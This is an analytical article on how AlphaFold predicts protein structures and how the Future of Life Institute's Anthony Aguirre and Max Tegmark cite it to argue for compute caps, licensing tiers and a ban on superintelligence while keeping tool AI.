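# AlphaFold as an argument for halting superintelligence and keeping tool AI

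## What AlphaFold does and what the campaigns ask for

AlphaFold is a family of AI models from Google DeepMind that predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 did what biologists had been attempting for about fifty years. Groups that want governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, cite AlphaFold as evidence that AI can bring large benefits without superintelligence. Judging that argument requires knowing how the model works, how accurate it is, and what the campaigners would forbid, since their proposals would still allow a good deal of powerful AI.

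### The protein structure problem

Proteins are chains of amino acids, small molecules that cells join in an order set by the genes. Each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids (the sequence) is easy to find because it follows from the DNA, but the shape is much harder to determine. Laboratories use X-ray crystallography, nuclear magnetic resonance or cryo-electron microscopy, and Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, estimated that this takes months to years for a single protein. They reported that experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 unique proteins, while billions of sequences were known.

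Christian Anfinsen, accepting the 1972 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, postulated that a protein's sequence should fully determine its structure, which gave reason to think that computers could predict structures from sequences. But a computer can't try every shape. Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein has 10^300 possible shapes, a figure repeated in DeepMind's announcement of its result, *AlphaFold* (2020). Simulating the physics of folding also took too much computing power, even for proteins of moderate size.

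Comparing related proteins turned out to be a better way to predict their structure. Related proteins in different species keep much the same shape while their sequences drift apart. If two positions tend to mutate together across the family, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often survives only when the other side changes to fit. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes decades of attempts to use these correlations to map which parts touch. The maps became much better around 2010 and improved again in 2017, when researchers applied deep learning to them.

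AlphaFold learned from known protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where structural biologists around the world deposit the structures they determine. Expert curators review each entry, and anyone can download it for free.

### What AlphaFold 2 takes in and puts out

The user gives AlphaFold 2 a protein's amino acid sequence. Standard search software then searches large databases for related sequences and lines them up in a grid called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each related protein and one column for each position in the chain. The model takes in this alignment and can also use a few structures of similar proteins as templates, if the Protein Data Bank has them. It outputs three-dimensional coordinates for every atom in the protein except the hydrogens.

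The network works in two stages. The first, called the Evoformer, is a stack of 48 processing blocks. Each block updates two tables and passes information both ways between them. One table is the alignment. The other has an entry for every pair of positions in the chain, which records what the network has inferred so far about how the two relate in space. Among any three positions, the distance between two of them can't exceed the sum of the other two distances, so the network revises each pair's entry using the other two sides of every triangle the pair belongs to.

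The second stage treats each amino acid as a small rigid body. All of them start at the same point, and the network moves and rotates them into place. It then feeds the result back through both stages several times to refine it. For a chain of 384 amino acids, this takes about a minute on one graphics processor, not counting the database search.

AlphaFold 2 also estimates the accuracy of its own predictions, which helps biologists who have no experimental structure to compare them with. The main score, pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test), runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how accurately the model has placed each amino acid relative to its neighbours. A second score, pTM, estimates the accuracy of the overall shape. Jumper and colleagues checked both on 10,795 protein chains whose structures had appeared after the training data ended, and found a correlation with true accuracy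 of 0.76 for pLDDT and 0.85 for pTM. The scores are therefore useful, but they don't guarantee accuracy for any single protein. A third measure, the predicted aligned error, can show when the model has predicted two parts of a protein correctly but set them at the wrong angle to each other, an error that pLDDT can miss.

DeepMind announced that it had trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank. The exact number must be somewhat lower, because DeepMind gave the same figure for the whole archive at the time, and the training set described in the later paper includes only structures released by 30 April 2018. During training, the network predicted a structure, and the training algorithm compared it with the experimental one and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. The developers then had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences,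 kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on these and the experimental structures together. The main training run took about a week on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips, and fine-tuning took four more days.

### How accurate it proved to be

The best evidence of AlphaFold's accuracy comes from a contest that DeepMind did not run. CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) began in 1994, after doubts had grown about published successes, some of which may have involved structures that the predictors already knew. Every two years the organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures have not yet been released. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the experimental results without knowing which team made which prediction. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, most of the targets are harder to predict than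 the average recent structure in the archive.

CASP's main score, the global distance test or GDT, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. The score is the average of the four percentages. A model with 70 percent of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 90 percent within 2 and all of them within 4 would score 90. Lupas and colleagues, who were among the assessors in 2020, write that a score around 20 is close to random and that 50 means roughly the right overall arrangement.

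At the fourteenth contest, CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. On the hardest targets, which had no detectable relatives of known structure, its median was 87.0. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, informally considers a score of about 90 competitive with experiment. Lupas and colleagues consider models fully equal to experimental ones only above 95, but they also place 92.4 in the range of experimental structures. Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

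Some of the assessors suspected cheating at first. Lupas's group had X-ray data on a membrane protein that it had failed to interpret for almost ten years. It put the protein forward as a target, reasoning that nobody could have seen a structure that had not been solved. The group then solved the structure readily using AlphaFold 2's prediction.

AlphaFold 2's limits were clear from the start. Its accuracy falls substantially when the search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it is much weaker on proteins that owe their shape mainly to contact with other proteins. Lupas and colleagues judged that it had solved the basic problem for most single proteins, given access to the databases. They also pointed out that it predicts a static shape, not how the chain folds into that shape, how it moves or what it binds to.

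DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs later built AlphaFold 3. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) describes it as covering DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs, and how these fit together with proteins. AlphaFold 2's predictions are in a free public database, run with the European Bioinformatics Institute, that has held more than 200 million structures since 2022. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports about 4.5 million users of the database's website. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind received half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction, and David Baker received the other half for the computational design of new proteins.

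### Narrow AI, tools, agents and superintelligence

The fullest statement of what the campaigners want is *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. It defines terms that much of the argument depends on.

Narrow AI, in his usage, is AI trained for one task or a small family of tasks, which needs retraining for anything else. Its results may surprise people, but the range of tasks it can do is predictable. A chess program, for example, can find moves that no human would foresee, but it can still only play chess. General-purpose AI handles many kinds of task, including some that nobody specifically trained it for. The usual examples are language models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

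Agency is a separate matter. A passive system supplies information and leaves the user to act on it, while an agent takes actions itself. Aguirre treats autonomy as a spectrum, calling an agent more autonomous the less human input or oversight it has.

AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence, which companies and researchers define in many ways. Aguirre uses a demanding definition, in which full AGI would perform roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously, at or above the level of top experts, and would learn new ones efficiently. Superintelligence would go well beyond that, outperforming even large groups of experts working together. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the 2025 petition for a prohibition, sets a slightly lower threshold for superintelligence, AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

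Aguirre uses "tool AI" more broadly than "narrow AI", to mean AI that stays under meaningful human control. It includes general systems of roughly human ability, and even some agents if they are narrow and controllable. For him, control means that people stay closely involved and make the important decisions. Where a system acts on its own, its developer must also be able to guarantee limits on what it will do, with a justified numerical estimate of the probability of failure. He hopes that mathematical proof will eventually supply such guarantees, but acknowledges that it now works only for short programs and simple properties. The strongest kind of tool AI has therefore yet to be invented for capable general systems.

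### The three-property test

Aguirre separates the tools from the systems he wants to stop by asking how strong a system is in autonomy, generality and intelligence, his reinterpretation of the letters in AGI.

A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or consequential real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. A self-driving car qualifies. A system is strong in generality if it has a wide range of uses, including tasks it wasn't deliberately trained for, and a real ability to learn new ones. His example is GPT-4. To be strong in intelligence, a system must match human experts at the tasks it does best, and AlphaFold is one of his examples.

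Aguirre argues that the danger is greatest in systems that combine all three properties. A self-driving car acts alone but only drives. AlphaFold does one thing, which no human expert can do by thought alone, and it takes no actions. He acknowledges that pushing a system very hard on one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build an extremely capable general system that nobody could easily turn into an agent. He also thinks that systems without all three properties can still do harm, and that a narrow, passive AI with expert knowledge of virology should probably face stricter rules than its three scores alone would suggest.

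### What "Keep the Future Human" would do

The first of Aguirre's four proposed measures is accounting, in which developers would report the computation used to train and run any model above 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP per second in operation. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The count would include computation used for other models that produced training data, so that a company could not leave out a large model's computation by reporting only a smaller model trained on its output.

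Aguirre also proposes hard caps of 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP per second in operation. He cites an estimate of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4, so the first cap would allow about fifty times as much. No model had reached that cap when he wrote in March 2025. By his rough figures, a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to handle text at human speed, which is far below the second cap. But he also estimates that OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, used something like 10^20 FLOP per second to match human speed on a set of abstract puzzles. The second cap would therefore limit systems of that kind to about human speed.

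Both caps would apply to every model, including narrow ones. They would be enforced through the chips, which a handful of companies design and make, and which can carry hardware that reports or limits their use. The United States would begin with a domestic pause, then negotiate with China and other countries that make advanced chips, and an international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would eventually take over. Aguirre acknowledges that better algorithms could weaken the caps by doing the same work with less computation. In image recognition, the computation needed has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. If frontier AI followed that pattern, developers would need only about a hundredth of the computation after five years, and a fixed cap would soon become ineffective.

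The third measure is liability. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if no one could prove they were at fault. Every company in the chain would be liable for all of the harm, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could face ordinary, fault-based liability instead by showing that its system is narrow, passive or weak, that it used far less computation than the caps allow, or that it is safe and controllable. Aguirre calls these exemptions safe harbours, and he expects the threat of strict liability to steer companies towards systems that qualify for them.

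Last, regulators would license AI by tier. The higher tiers would require a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
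| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus features such as a permanent off-switch |
| 4 | Above either computation cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

AlphaFold falls in tier 1 of this scheme. The scheme is milder than the slogan of closing the gates to AGI. A system strong in all three properties but below the caps could in principle get a licence, if its developer could make the safety case. Only tier 4 is an outright ban, and countries could lift it by agreement. In practice, Aguirre expects tier 3 to work much like a prohibition for now, because nobody knows how to give the guarantees it requires.

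The plan would leave AlphaFold and similar models almost untouched, but would hold back, perhaps for a long time, the autonomous general agents that the leading AI companies are trying to build. Aguirre accepts that this would delay some medical advances, but argues that people would still get almost everything they want from AI. AlphaFold is an obvious example to cite in support. But it is one model for one problem, which leaves open how much its success can show about what the world would lose by giving up autonomous general agents.

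## How the Future of Life Institute uses AlphaFold

Aguirre and Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with him, have both cited AlphaFold in arguing for tools instead of AGI. It comes up in Aguirre's essay, on the institute's podcast and in a Tegmark conference talk, usually for no more than a sentence. Sometimes it is only an example of narrow AI, which hardly anyone would dispute. At other times it is used to support a promise that science and medicine would lose little under a ban, which needs much stronger evidence.

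The contrast between tools and AGI is older than Aguirre's essay. The Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build Tool AI, not AGI* (2024), a video posted on 20 December, shows Tegmark speaking at Web Summit, a large technology conference. The essay, published on 5 March 2025, added definitions, numbers and a policy.

### AlphaFold as an example of narrow AI

Aguirre wrote "Keep the Future Human" for general readers and explains neural networks from the beginning. In the acknowledgements, he says that the opinions are his own and not the institute's official position, though the two are compatible. He names AlphaFold four times, three of them in lists.

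In a table of AI types, Aguirre lists DeepMind's AlphaFold as an example of narrow AI, along with image recognition software, chess programs, and voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. He claims only that AlphaFold belongs to this category, which covers a wide range of ability, since an appendix rates AlphaFold as strong in intelligence and Siri as not.

Tool AI has a separate row in the same table, and AlphaFold isn't in it. The examples there are advanced coding assistants, AI-powered research tools, data analysis platforms, and agents that are competent but narrow and controllable. Aguirre defines tool AI in that row as a combination of general-purpose AI of roughly human ability, narrow AI and guaranteed control. By that definition, AlphaFold could be a component of a tool. Later in the essay he uses the term more loosely, for any AI that people can control, and gives AlphaGo, DeepMind's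 program for the board game Go, as an example of a capable but narrow system. A reader can infer that AlphaFold is a tool too, but Aguirre never says so. It is less clear whether AlphaFold can represent the whole category, because most of the examples in the tool AI row are much more general.

The other two list entries are in the appendix that explains Aguirre's regulatory tiers. It lists AlphaFold as a system without strong generality, alongside autonomous vehicles and image generators, and as a system with strong intelligence, alongside OpenAI's o3 and DeepMind's MuZero. Aguirre also counts MuZero, which learns to play games without being told the rules, as strong in generality. That would put it in tier 2, where a developer needs an approved safety case before release, while AlphaFold would stay in tier 1. The tiers therefore depend on the kind of system, and AlphaFold's scientific value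 plays no part in its lenient treatment.

### The computation footnote

The fourth mention of AlphaFold is in a footnote to the chapter on what people should build instead of AGI. In this part of the chapter, Aguirre argues that tool AI can provide almost everything humanity wants.

He begins with existing general-purpose models, which he thinks people have barely started to use. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, a former DeepMind researcher, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth even if nobody trained anything larger. Then he turns to narrow systems. He says that some of the most capable AI generates speech or images, makes scientific predictions or plays games, and that these systems are superhuman at their tasks while using far less computation than his caps would allow. Last, he argues that such tools would speed up research done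 by people, since physics already has physicists, who need better instruments from AI.

The footnote on AlphaFold's computation belongs to the middle step. It reads, "DeepMind's alphafold system used only 100,000th of GPT-4's FLOP number". Aguirre puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so AlphaFold would have needed about 2 × 10^20.

The total implied by the footnote looks too low for AlphaFold 2. Jumper and colleagues trained it on 64 of Google's third-generation TPU chips (128 cores) for about a week, then fine-tuned it for four days. Google rates each chip at a peak of about 123 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Aguirre also counts 16-bit operations. At peak speed, 64 chips would perform about 7.5 × 10^21 operations in eleven days, but real training runs fall well short of peak. If these chips averaged 40 percent of it, the total would be about 3 × 10^21, which is 15 times what the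 footnote implies and about 1/7,000 of GPT-4's total.

The footnote doesn't specify a version, so Aguirre may have meant the smaller 2018 AlphaFold. For AlphaFold 2, "a few hundredths of a percent" would have been safer than "100,000th", which is a thousandth of a percent.

Aguirre's accounting rules would raise the number further. DeepMind trained the final AlphaFold 2 partly on an earlier network's predictions, so the total would include the computation used to train that network and generate its predictions. But his rules exclude trial models that developers discard based on human judgement, so AlphaFold's failed experiments would not count.

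| Computation, in FLOP | Total | Share of the 10^27 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by Aguirre's footnote | 2 × 10^20 | 1 in 5 million |
| AlphaFold 2, chips at 40 percent of peak | 3 × 10^21 | about 1 in 330,000 |
| AlphaFold 2, chips at full peak | 7.5 × 10^21 | about 1 in 130,000 |
| Full-peak figure tripled, for the earlier network and its predictions | 2.2 × 10^22 | about 1 in 45,000 |
| GPT-4, by Aguirre's figure | 2 × 10^25 | 1 in 50 |

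The error, if it is one, does not change the conclusion, because even the tripled figure is less than 1/400 of the 10^25 FLOP at which developers would have to start reporting. The speed cap would not affect AlphaFold 2 either, which predicts the structure of a medium-sized protein in about a minute on one older chip. By Aguirre's rough conversion, it would take about a hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips to reach his limit of 10^20 FLOP per second.

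However, a narrow model that helped design dangerous viruses could be as small as AlphaFold, so a limit on computation wouldn't catch it. Aguirre's stricter treatment of expert virology systems would have to cover it instead.

AlphaFold's small computation budget is evidence that models built like it would fit easily under the caps, but it doesn't show the same for the other tools he has in mind. Two footnotes later, he describes how he expects developers to use a limited computation budget, perhaps with half going to a general model and half to making that model extremely good at a narrower range of tasks. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, each half could be as large as 5 × 10^26, which is 25 times GPT-4's total and well over 60,000 times AlphaFold 2's. Such a tool would be a general model with a speciality, and the caps could limit how good it became.

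FLOP totals also leave out what was probably the most expensive ingredient, the decades of laboratory work behind the structures that AlphaFold learned from.

### What Aguirre concedes

Aguirre does not claim in the essay that AlphaFold has sped up medicine or biology. He argues for medical benefits in general terms, writing that biologists, chemists and medical researchers want powerful tools and would gain enormously from them. He says that people "may lose surprisingly little" by forgoing superintelligence, but acknowledges that curing all diseases would take longer without it and calls the delay "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because even the best medical advances would be little use if AI led to a global conflict or the collapse of society.

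The version of the chapter on the Keep the Future Human campaign's site, *Engineering the future*, opens by offering "all of the benefits without the risks" if AI remains a human tool. Aguirre's argument doesn't support "all". In the chapter itself, he writes "almost everything" and admits to a delay.

He also admits that narrow systems may have weaknesses in unusual cases because they are narrow. AlphaFold 2 has such a weakness, since it is much less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

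The footnote after the one on AlphaFold is about self-driving cars. Driving looks like a narrow task, and fairly small AI systems can do it reasonably well, but Aguirre points out that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive as reliably as safety demands. This is a difficulty for the idea of collecting benefits one narrow system at a time. Some problems that look narrow can be solved from their own data, as protein structure largely was, but others need broad understanding to get the last few percent of cases right. Aguirre replies that AI doesn't have to be either totally narrow or fully general, and that many designs lie in between. That may well be right, but those designs are less like AlphaFold and harder to keep from becoming general agents.

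He is also cautious about whether people could manage powerful tools, and answers "a clear...maybe". He expects tool AI to put many people out of work over a period of years, and he thinks publishing the most powerful models for anyone to modify would be too dangerous. AlphaFold raises few of these worries. It is free to use, it doesn't imitate people, and biologists have mostly used it to do more biology. A campaign that uses AlphaFold as its example of tool AI has chosen one of the tools that would be easiest to live with.

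### "A thousand different domains"

Eight days after the essay, Aguirre discussed it with Gus Docker, host of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in the episode *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025). The episode reached listeners who already follow AI risk, and Docker said some of them would be sceptical that governments could act. Early in the conversation, Aguirre again used AlphaFold as a familiar example, listing "narrow purpose things like AlphaGo and AlphaFold" among the AI tools of recent years and calling them all great.

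Later Docker raised a sceptic's complaint that people had been about to explore the universe and discover every scientific theory with the help of superintelligence, and now someone wanted to stop it. Aguirre answered that the AI people had been about to build would do those things, not the people themselves. He would rather have tools that make scientists better at science, partly because handing over the deep questions would take the enjoyment and meaning out of science for a physicist like him. This argument for tools doesn't depend on superintelligence being dangerous. It is a scientist's argument, though, and a patient waiting for a treatment might care much less about who found it.

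Aguirre then conceded more about speed than he had in the essay. He said a superintelligence would probably find a cure for cancer faster than human scientists with AI tools, but asked whether people needed it in ten minutes or could "wait five or 10 years". The essay gives no length of time. In the podcast, he gives the figure in a rhetorical question and offers no calculation for it, so it shows the delay he considers tolerable rather than one he has estimated.

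Docker made the broadest claim about AlphaFold in these discussions. He said that closing the gates to AGI would not mean closing them to AlphaFold, and that researchers could be "pushing the frontier on systems like AlphaFold in a thousand different domains". Aguirre agreed and added that people could combine such systems in various ways, but neither man gave a second scientific example. The claim goes far beyond the essay, where AlphaFold appears only as one small model and in a few lists. Building a thousand such systems would require a thousand problems that suit the same method, each with enough data and a clear measure of success.

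Aguirre's own example was an AI laboratory assistant, reasonably competent but not a Nobel-level biologist, that would run AlphaFold "and lots of other tools like it" alongside a human scientist. AlphaFold only predicts a protein's structure. Someone or something else has to choose the protein, judge whether the prediction is good enough, decide what to test and plan the experiment. In Aguirre's example, the assistant does part of this, so it needs to be fairly general and somewhat autonomous.

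It is unclear how the three-property test would treat this arrangement. Aguirre keeps the assistant out of the danger zone by keeping its own intelligence modest, but the AlphaFold-like systems it runs are expert-level or better. A regulator who assessed the assistant alone would find a middling general system. One who assessed it together with its tools might find high generality and intelligence, and the result of the test would then depend on its autonomy. Aguirre anticipates this in his essay and allows combinations that are highly general and capable as a whole, as long as people can follow what the parts are doing and strictly control the result. So in the more ambitious version of tool AI, safety comes from human control of the whole combination. AlphaFold can't show whether that control would work, because it takes no actions that anyone would need to control.

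Aguirre also described systems "like AlphaFold that are just super intelligent, but very narrow", according to the Future of Life Institute's machine-generated transcript of the conversation. The wording is loose, because by his own definition a superintelligence has to outperform people at nearly everything, and AlphaFold is nowhere near that. But AlphaFold is enough to establish that a system can far exceed human ability in one field without being general or autonomous.

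Aguirre then warned that he had made things sound easier than they are, because strengthening one of the three properties tends to strengthen the others. Keeping AI systems as tools would take deliberate effort and the right incentives. AlphaFold's history shows a little of this effect, since AlphaFold 3 covers a wider range of molecules than AlphaFold 2. But AlphaFold 3 still only predicts molecular structures and has not gained any ability to act. The effect that worries Aguirre therefore seems weak so far in narrow scientific models, and he has more reason to worry about the laboratory assistant.

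Another part of the conversation helps explain the computation footnote. Aguirre said that developers had made models perhaps ten times more efficient since GPT-4, but he doubted that anyone could match GPT-4's general competence with a thousandth of its computation, let alone a millionth. AlphaFold 2 used less than a thousandth. If he is right, AlphaFold needed so little computation because it was narrow, and a cap on computation could separate narrow systems from general ones for a long time. If efficiency improved much more than he expects, a general system might one day need no more computation than a narrow one does now, and the cap would have to be lowered towards the amount that models like AlphaFold use.

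### Tegmark's "95% AI"

Tegmark returned to Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2025 to speak to founders, investors and technology workers about what he called the 95% AI. *The 95% AI*, Web Summit's account of the talk, describes this as "controllable tools with one or two powers (e.g., AlphaFold, self-driving cars)". The three possible powers are domain intelligence, generality and autonomy, which are Aguirre's three properties under slightly different names. Tegmark said that tools with one or two powers complement people and pose no existential threat, while AI with all three could replace people altogether.

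Web Summit used AI to produce the article from an AI transcription of the talk, and it asks readers to check important information. The account fits the institute's other material closely enough that Tegmark very probably did use AlphaFold as an example, but the exact wording is less certain. "Controllable tools" could be the software's summary of something longer.

The 95 percent in the name is the share of Americans who, according to Tegmark, prefer AI tools that solve problems to a superintelligence that could make humans obsolete. The name is easy to misread as a claim that tool AI would deliver 95 percent of the benefits of AI. Tegmark does make a strong claim about benefits: according to Web Summit, he said that saving lives in healthcare and on the roads, and transforming drug discovery and materials science, do not require superintelligence. But the public's preference is not evidence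 of how much the tools can do, because people who want AlphaFold and no superintelligence could be wrong about what they would give up.

Tegmark's version of the argument is also simpler than Aguirre's. Aguirre thinks that systems strong in two of the three properties carry higher risks and need major efforts to manage, and he puts them in tier 2. According to Web Summit's account, Tegmark counts a system with one or two of the properties as a controllable tool. AlphaFold makes this rule look safer than it is, because AlphaFold has only one of the properties. A system with expert knowledge across every science and no autonomy would have two, and Aguirre would regulate it much more tightly.

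Tegmark's other scientific example came from his own research group, which works on what he calls vericoding. A person writes a precise description of what a program should do, and an AI produces both the program and a mathematical proof that it meets the description. He gave a success rate of 96 percent. Vericoding is more relevant to controlling capable AI than AlphaFold is, since Aguirre hopes such proofs will eventually guarantee limits on what general systems can do. But a proof shows only that a program matches its description, so the person writing the description still has to get it right. Describing safe behaviour for a general AI system is much harder than describing a function that sorts a list.

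Tegmark also wanted to prohibit superintelligence until scientists can assure that it is safe and controllable and the public accepts it. He compared the oversight he had in mind with that of medicines. He answered the claim that superintelligence is inevitable by pointing out that countries had banned human cloning. He also dismissed the argument that China would go ahead anyway, saying that a government so concerned with control would not allow a system it couldn't control. He used AlphaFold to show the audience what they could keep under such a prohibition.

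### "A Better Path for AI"

Aguirre's 2026 essay series, "A Better Path for AI", focuses more on what AI companies are competing for. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode of 11 May 2026, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, covers the series. The show notes list four races, for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence, which they say can concentrate power and weaken people's control over their own lives. Aguirre's alternative is "purpose-built AI tools under meaningful human control", with liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

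The notes do not mention AlphaFold, though "purpose-built" describes it better than anything in the 2025 definition of tool AI. In "Keep the Future Human", a system is acceptable if it lacks at least one of three properties or if its developer can guarantee control. Under the newer contrast between tools and replacements, a system's effect on the people around it also matters. AlphaFold does well by that standard. When Lupas's group used AlphaFold 2's prediction to interpret its old X-ray data, for example, the model did a job that no member of the group could have done, and the biologists did the rest of the work.

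Whether an AI system is a tool or a replacement for workers depends partly on how employers use it. The same coding assistant can help a programmer or allow a company to hire fewer programmers. AlphaFold is a clear but atypical example of a tool, because no one was predicting structures by thought alone and so it had few workers to displace.

### Four uses of the example

Across these essays and talks, AlphaFold serves four purposes, and each would need something different from it.

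| Use | Where it appears | What AlphaFold would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration of a category | Aguirre's table of AI types and his tier notes; his opening remarks on the podcast | That it is narrow and highly capable |
| Proof of possibility | Aguirre's podcast remark about systems that are extremely intelligent but narrow | That one superhuman scientific system works without generality or autonomy |
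| Evidence of low cost | Aguirre's footnote on computation | That it needed far less computation than the caps allow |
| Reassurance that benefits would survive a halt | Docker's "thousand different domains"; Tegmark's "95% AI" | That many other problems would yield to similar systems, soon enough to matter |

AlphaFold is an accurate but replaceable illustration. Aguirre could have used AlphaGo instead in every list without changing his argument, and he did use it in his discussion of tool AI.

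AlphaFold is much better than AlphaGo as proof that narrow AI can do valuable work. Beating people at a board game has no obvious use outside the game, while scientists had wanted to predict protein structures for fifty years. This one case refutes the claim that only general or autonomous AI can produce a major scientific result, but not the more careful view that narrow AI will solve some problems and leave the most valuable ones for general systems.

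Although the number is doubtful, the evidence on cost holds up if cost means computation. The evidence doesn't cover the cost of collecting the data or finding out which problems a narrow model can solve.

Using AlphaFold to reassure people that they can have the benefits of AI without superintelligence requires the strongest claims about it, and Aguirre, Docker and Tegmark support this use the least. None of them estimates how many fields could have a system like AlphaFold, or how long the discoveries would take without general agents. This gap matters less for Aguirre's essay, because he accepts a delay and argues that safety is worth it. Tegmark and Docker rely more on the benefits arriving anyway, so their argument gets weaker with every important problem that turns out to need more than a narrow tool.

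## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and allied writers

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute brought the contrast between tools and superintelligence to a much larger audience with a one-sentence petition, the Statement on Superintelligence. The petition mentions "innovative AI tools" without naming AlphaFold or any other example. Tegmark gave AlphaFold as an example in a debate about the Statement later that year. Other groups that want to stop or slow superintelligence usually describe what they would keep in broad terms, and they disagree about how much beyond AlphaFold they would include.

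### One sentence and two conditions

The institute launched the Statement on 22 October 2025. The Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. It sets no deadline and doesn't specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met.

The Future of Life Institute put a short preamble, headed "Context", above the demand. It begins, "Innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity." The rest is about the companies that aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade and the harms people fear from it, ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction.

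The 2025 statement's claim about tools is modest, since it doesn't imply that they would bring as much benefit as superintelligence could. Someone could sign it while believing that superintelligence would cure far more diseases but is too dangerous to build yet. The Keep the Future Human campaign goes much further by offering "all of the benefits without the risks."

According to the preamble, the petition aims to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so that people with doubts learn that many others share them. A list of approved AI systems would have added little to that. Naming AlphaFold might also have been awkward, because Google DeepMind built it. Beatrice Nolan's Fortune report on the launch, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (2025), listed Google DeepMind with Meta and OpenAI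 among the laboratories pursuing superintelligence.

Read strictly, the demand would leave almost all AI alone, including AlphaFold, today's language models and even general systems as good as human experts. But it covers developing superintelligence as well as releasing it, and developers can't always tell in advance how capable a model will be. An effective ban would therefore have to stop them somewhere short of superintelligence. How much useful AI the world gave up would depend on how far short, and the signatories have not agreed on that.

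The institute has also used two definitions. The Statement sets the threshold at "essentially all cognitive tasks". Chase Hardin's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks"; the institute's site now dates the release to March 2026. AlphaFold is nowhere near either threshold, so the difference matters mainly for general models. A general model that beat every human at mathematics, programming and laboratory planning, but was poor at many other things, might count as superintelligence under the press release's definition but not the Statement's.

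The Future of Life Institute's published signature totals differ too. The petition's site has shown 71,390, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected, while the institute gives 134,015 in its list of open letters. The counts may date from different times.

### What the signatories wanted to keep

Neither the Statement nor Hardin's press release mentions AlphaFold. The press release describes the alternative to superintelligence as "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems in health, energy, education, and beyond". AlphaFold fits the words "specific problems" well, but so would many systems that nobody has built.

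Several signatories gave curing disease as an example of what they wanted from AI. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wanted rapid development of "powerful AI tools that help cure diseases" and called superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked for specific tools that could help cure diseases and strengthen national security. None of the signatories Hardin quoted named an existing system that did what they asked for.

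The actor Stephen Fry made the strongest of these claims, saying there was "simply no need" for superintelligence "to get the most from what AI has to offer mankind". That would be true only if superintelligence had nothing valuable to add. The historian Yuval Noah Harari agreed that it was unnecessary, but argued that controllable tools would deliver AI's benefits "far more reliably and safely". His claim is easier to defend because it leaves open that superintelligence might do more good if everything went well.

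Other supporters did not argue that tools were enough. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers to sign, said that frontier AI systems could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks within a few years, and that this could "unlock solutions to major global challenges". He wanted scientists to work out how to build systems incapable of harming people, so that the world could "safely advance toward superintelligence". Jon Wolfsthal, a former national security official, spoke of enjoying "the benefits of AI and AGI". Both object to building such systems before anyone can control them. AlphaFold does little to support that argument, which would still hold if narrow tools proved disappointing.

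Signatories disagreed about whether the statement called for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Mary-Anne Williams, a professor at UNSW Sydney and another signatory, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" in Asia Times. Both readings fit the text, because a prohibition with conditions for lifting it is also a safety requirement.

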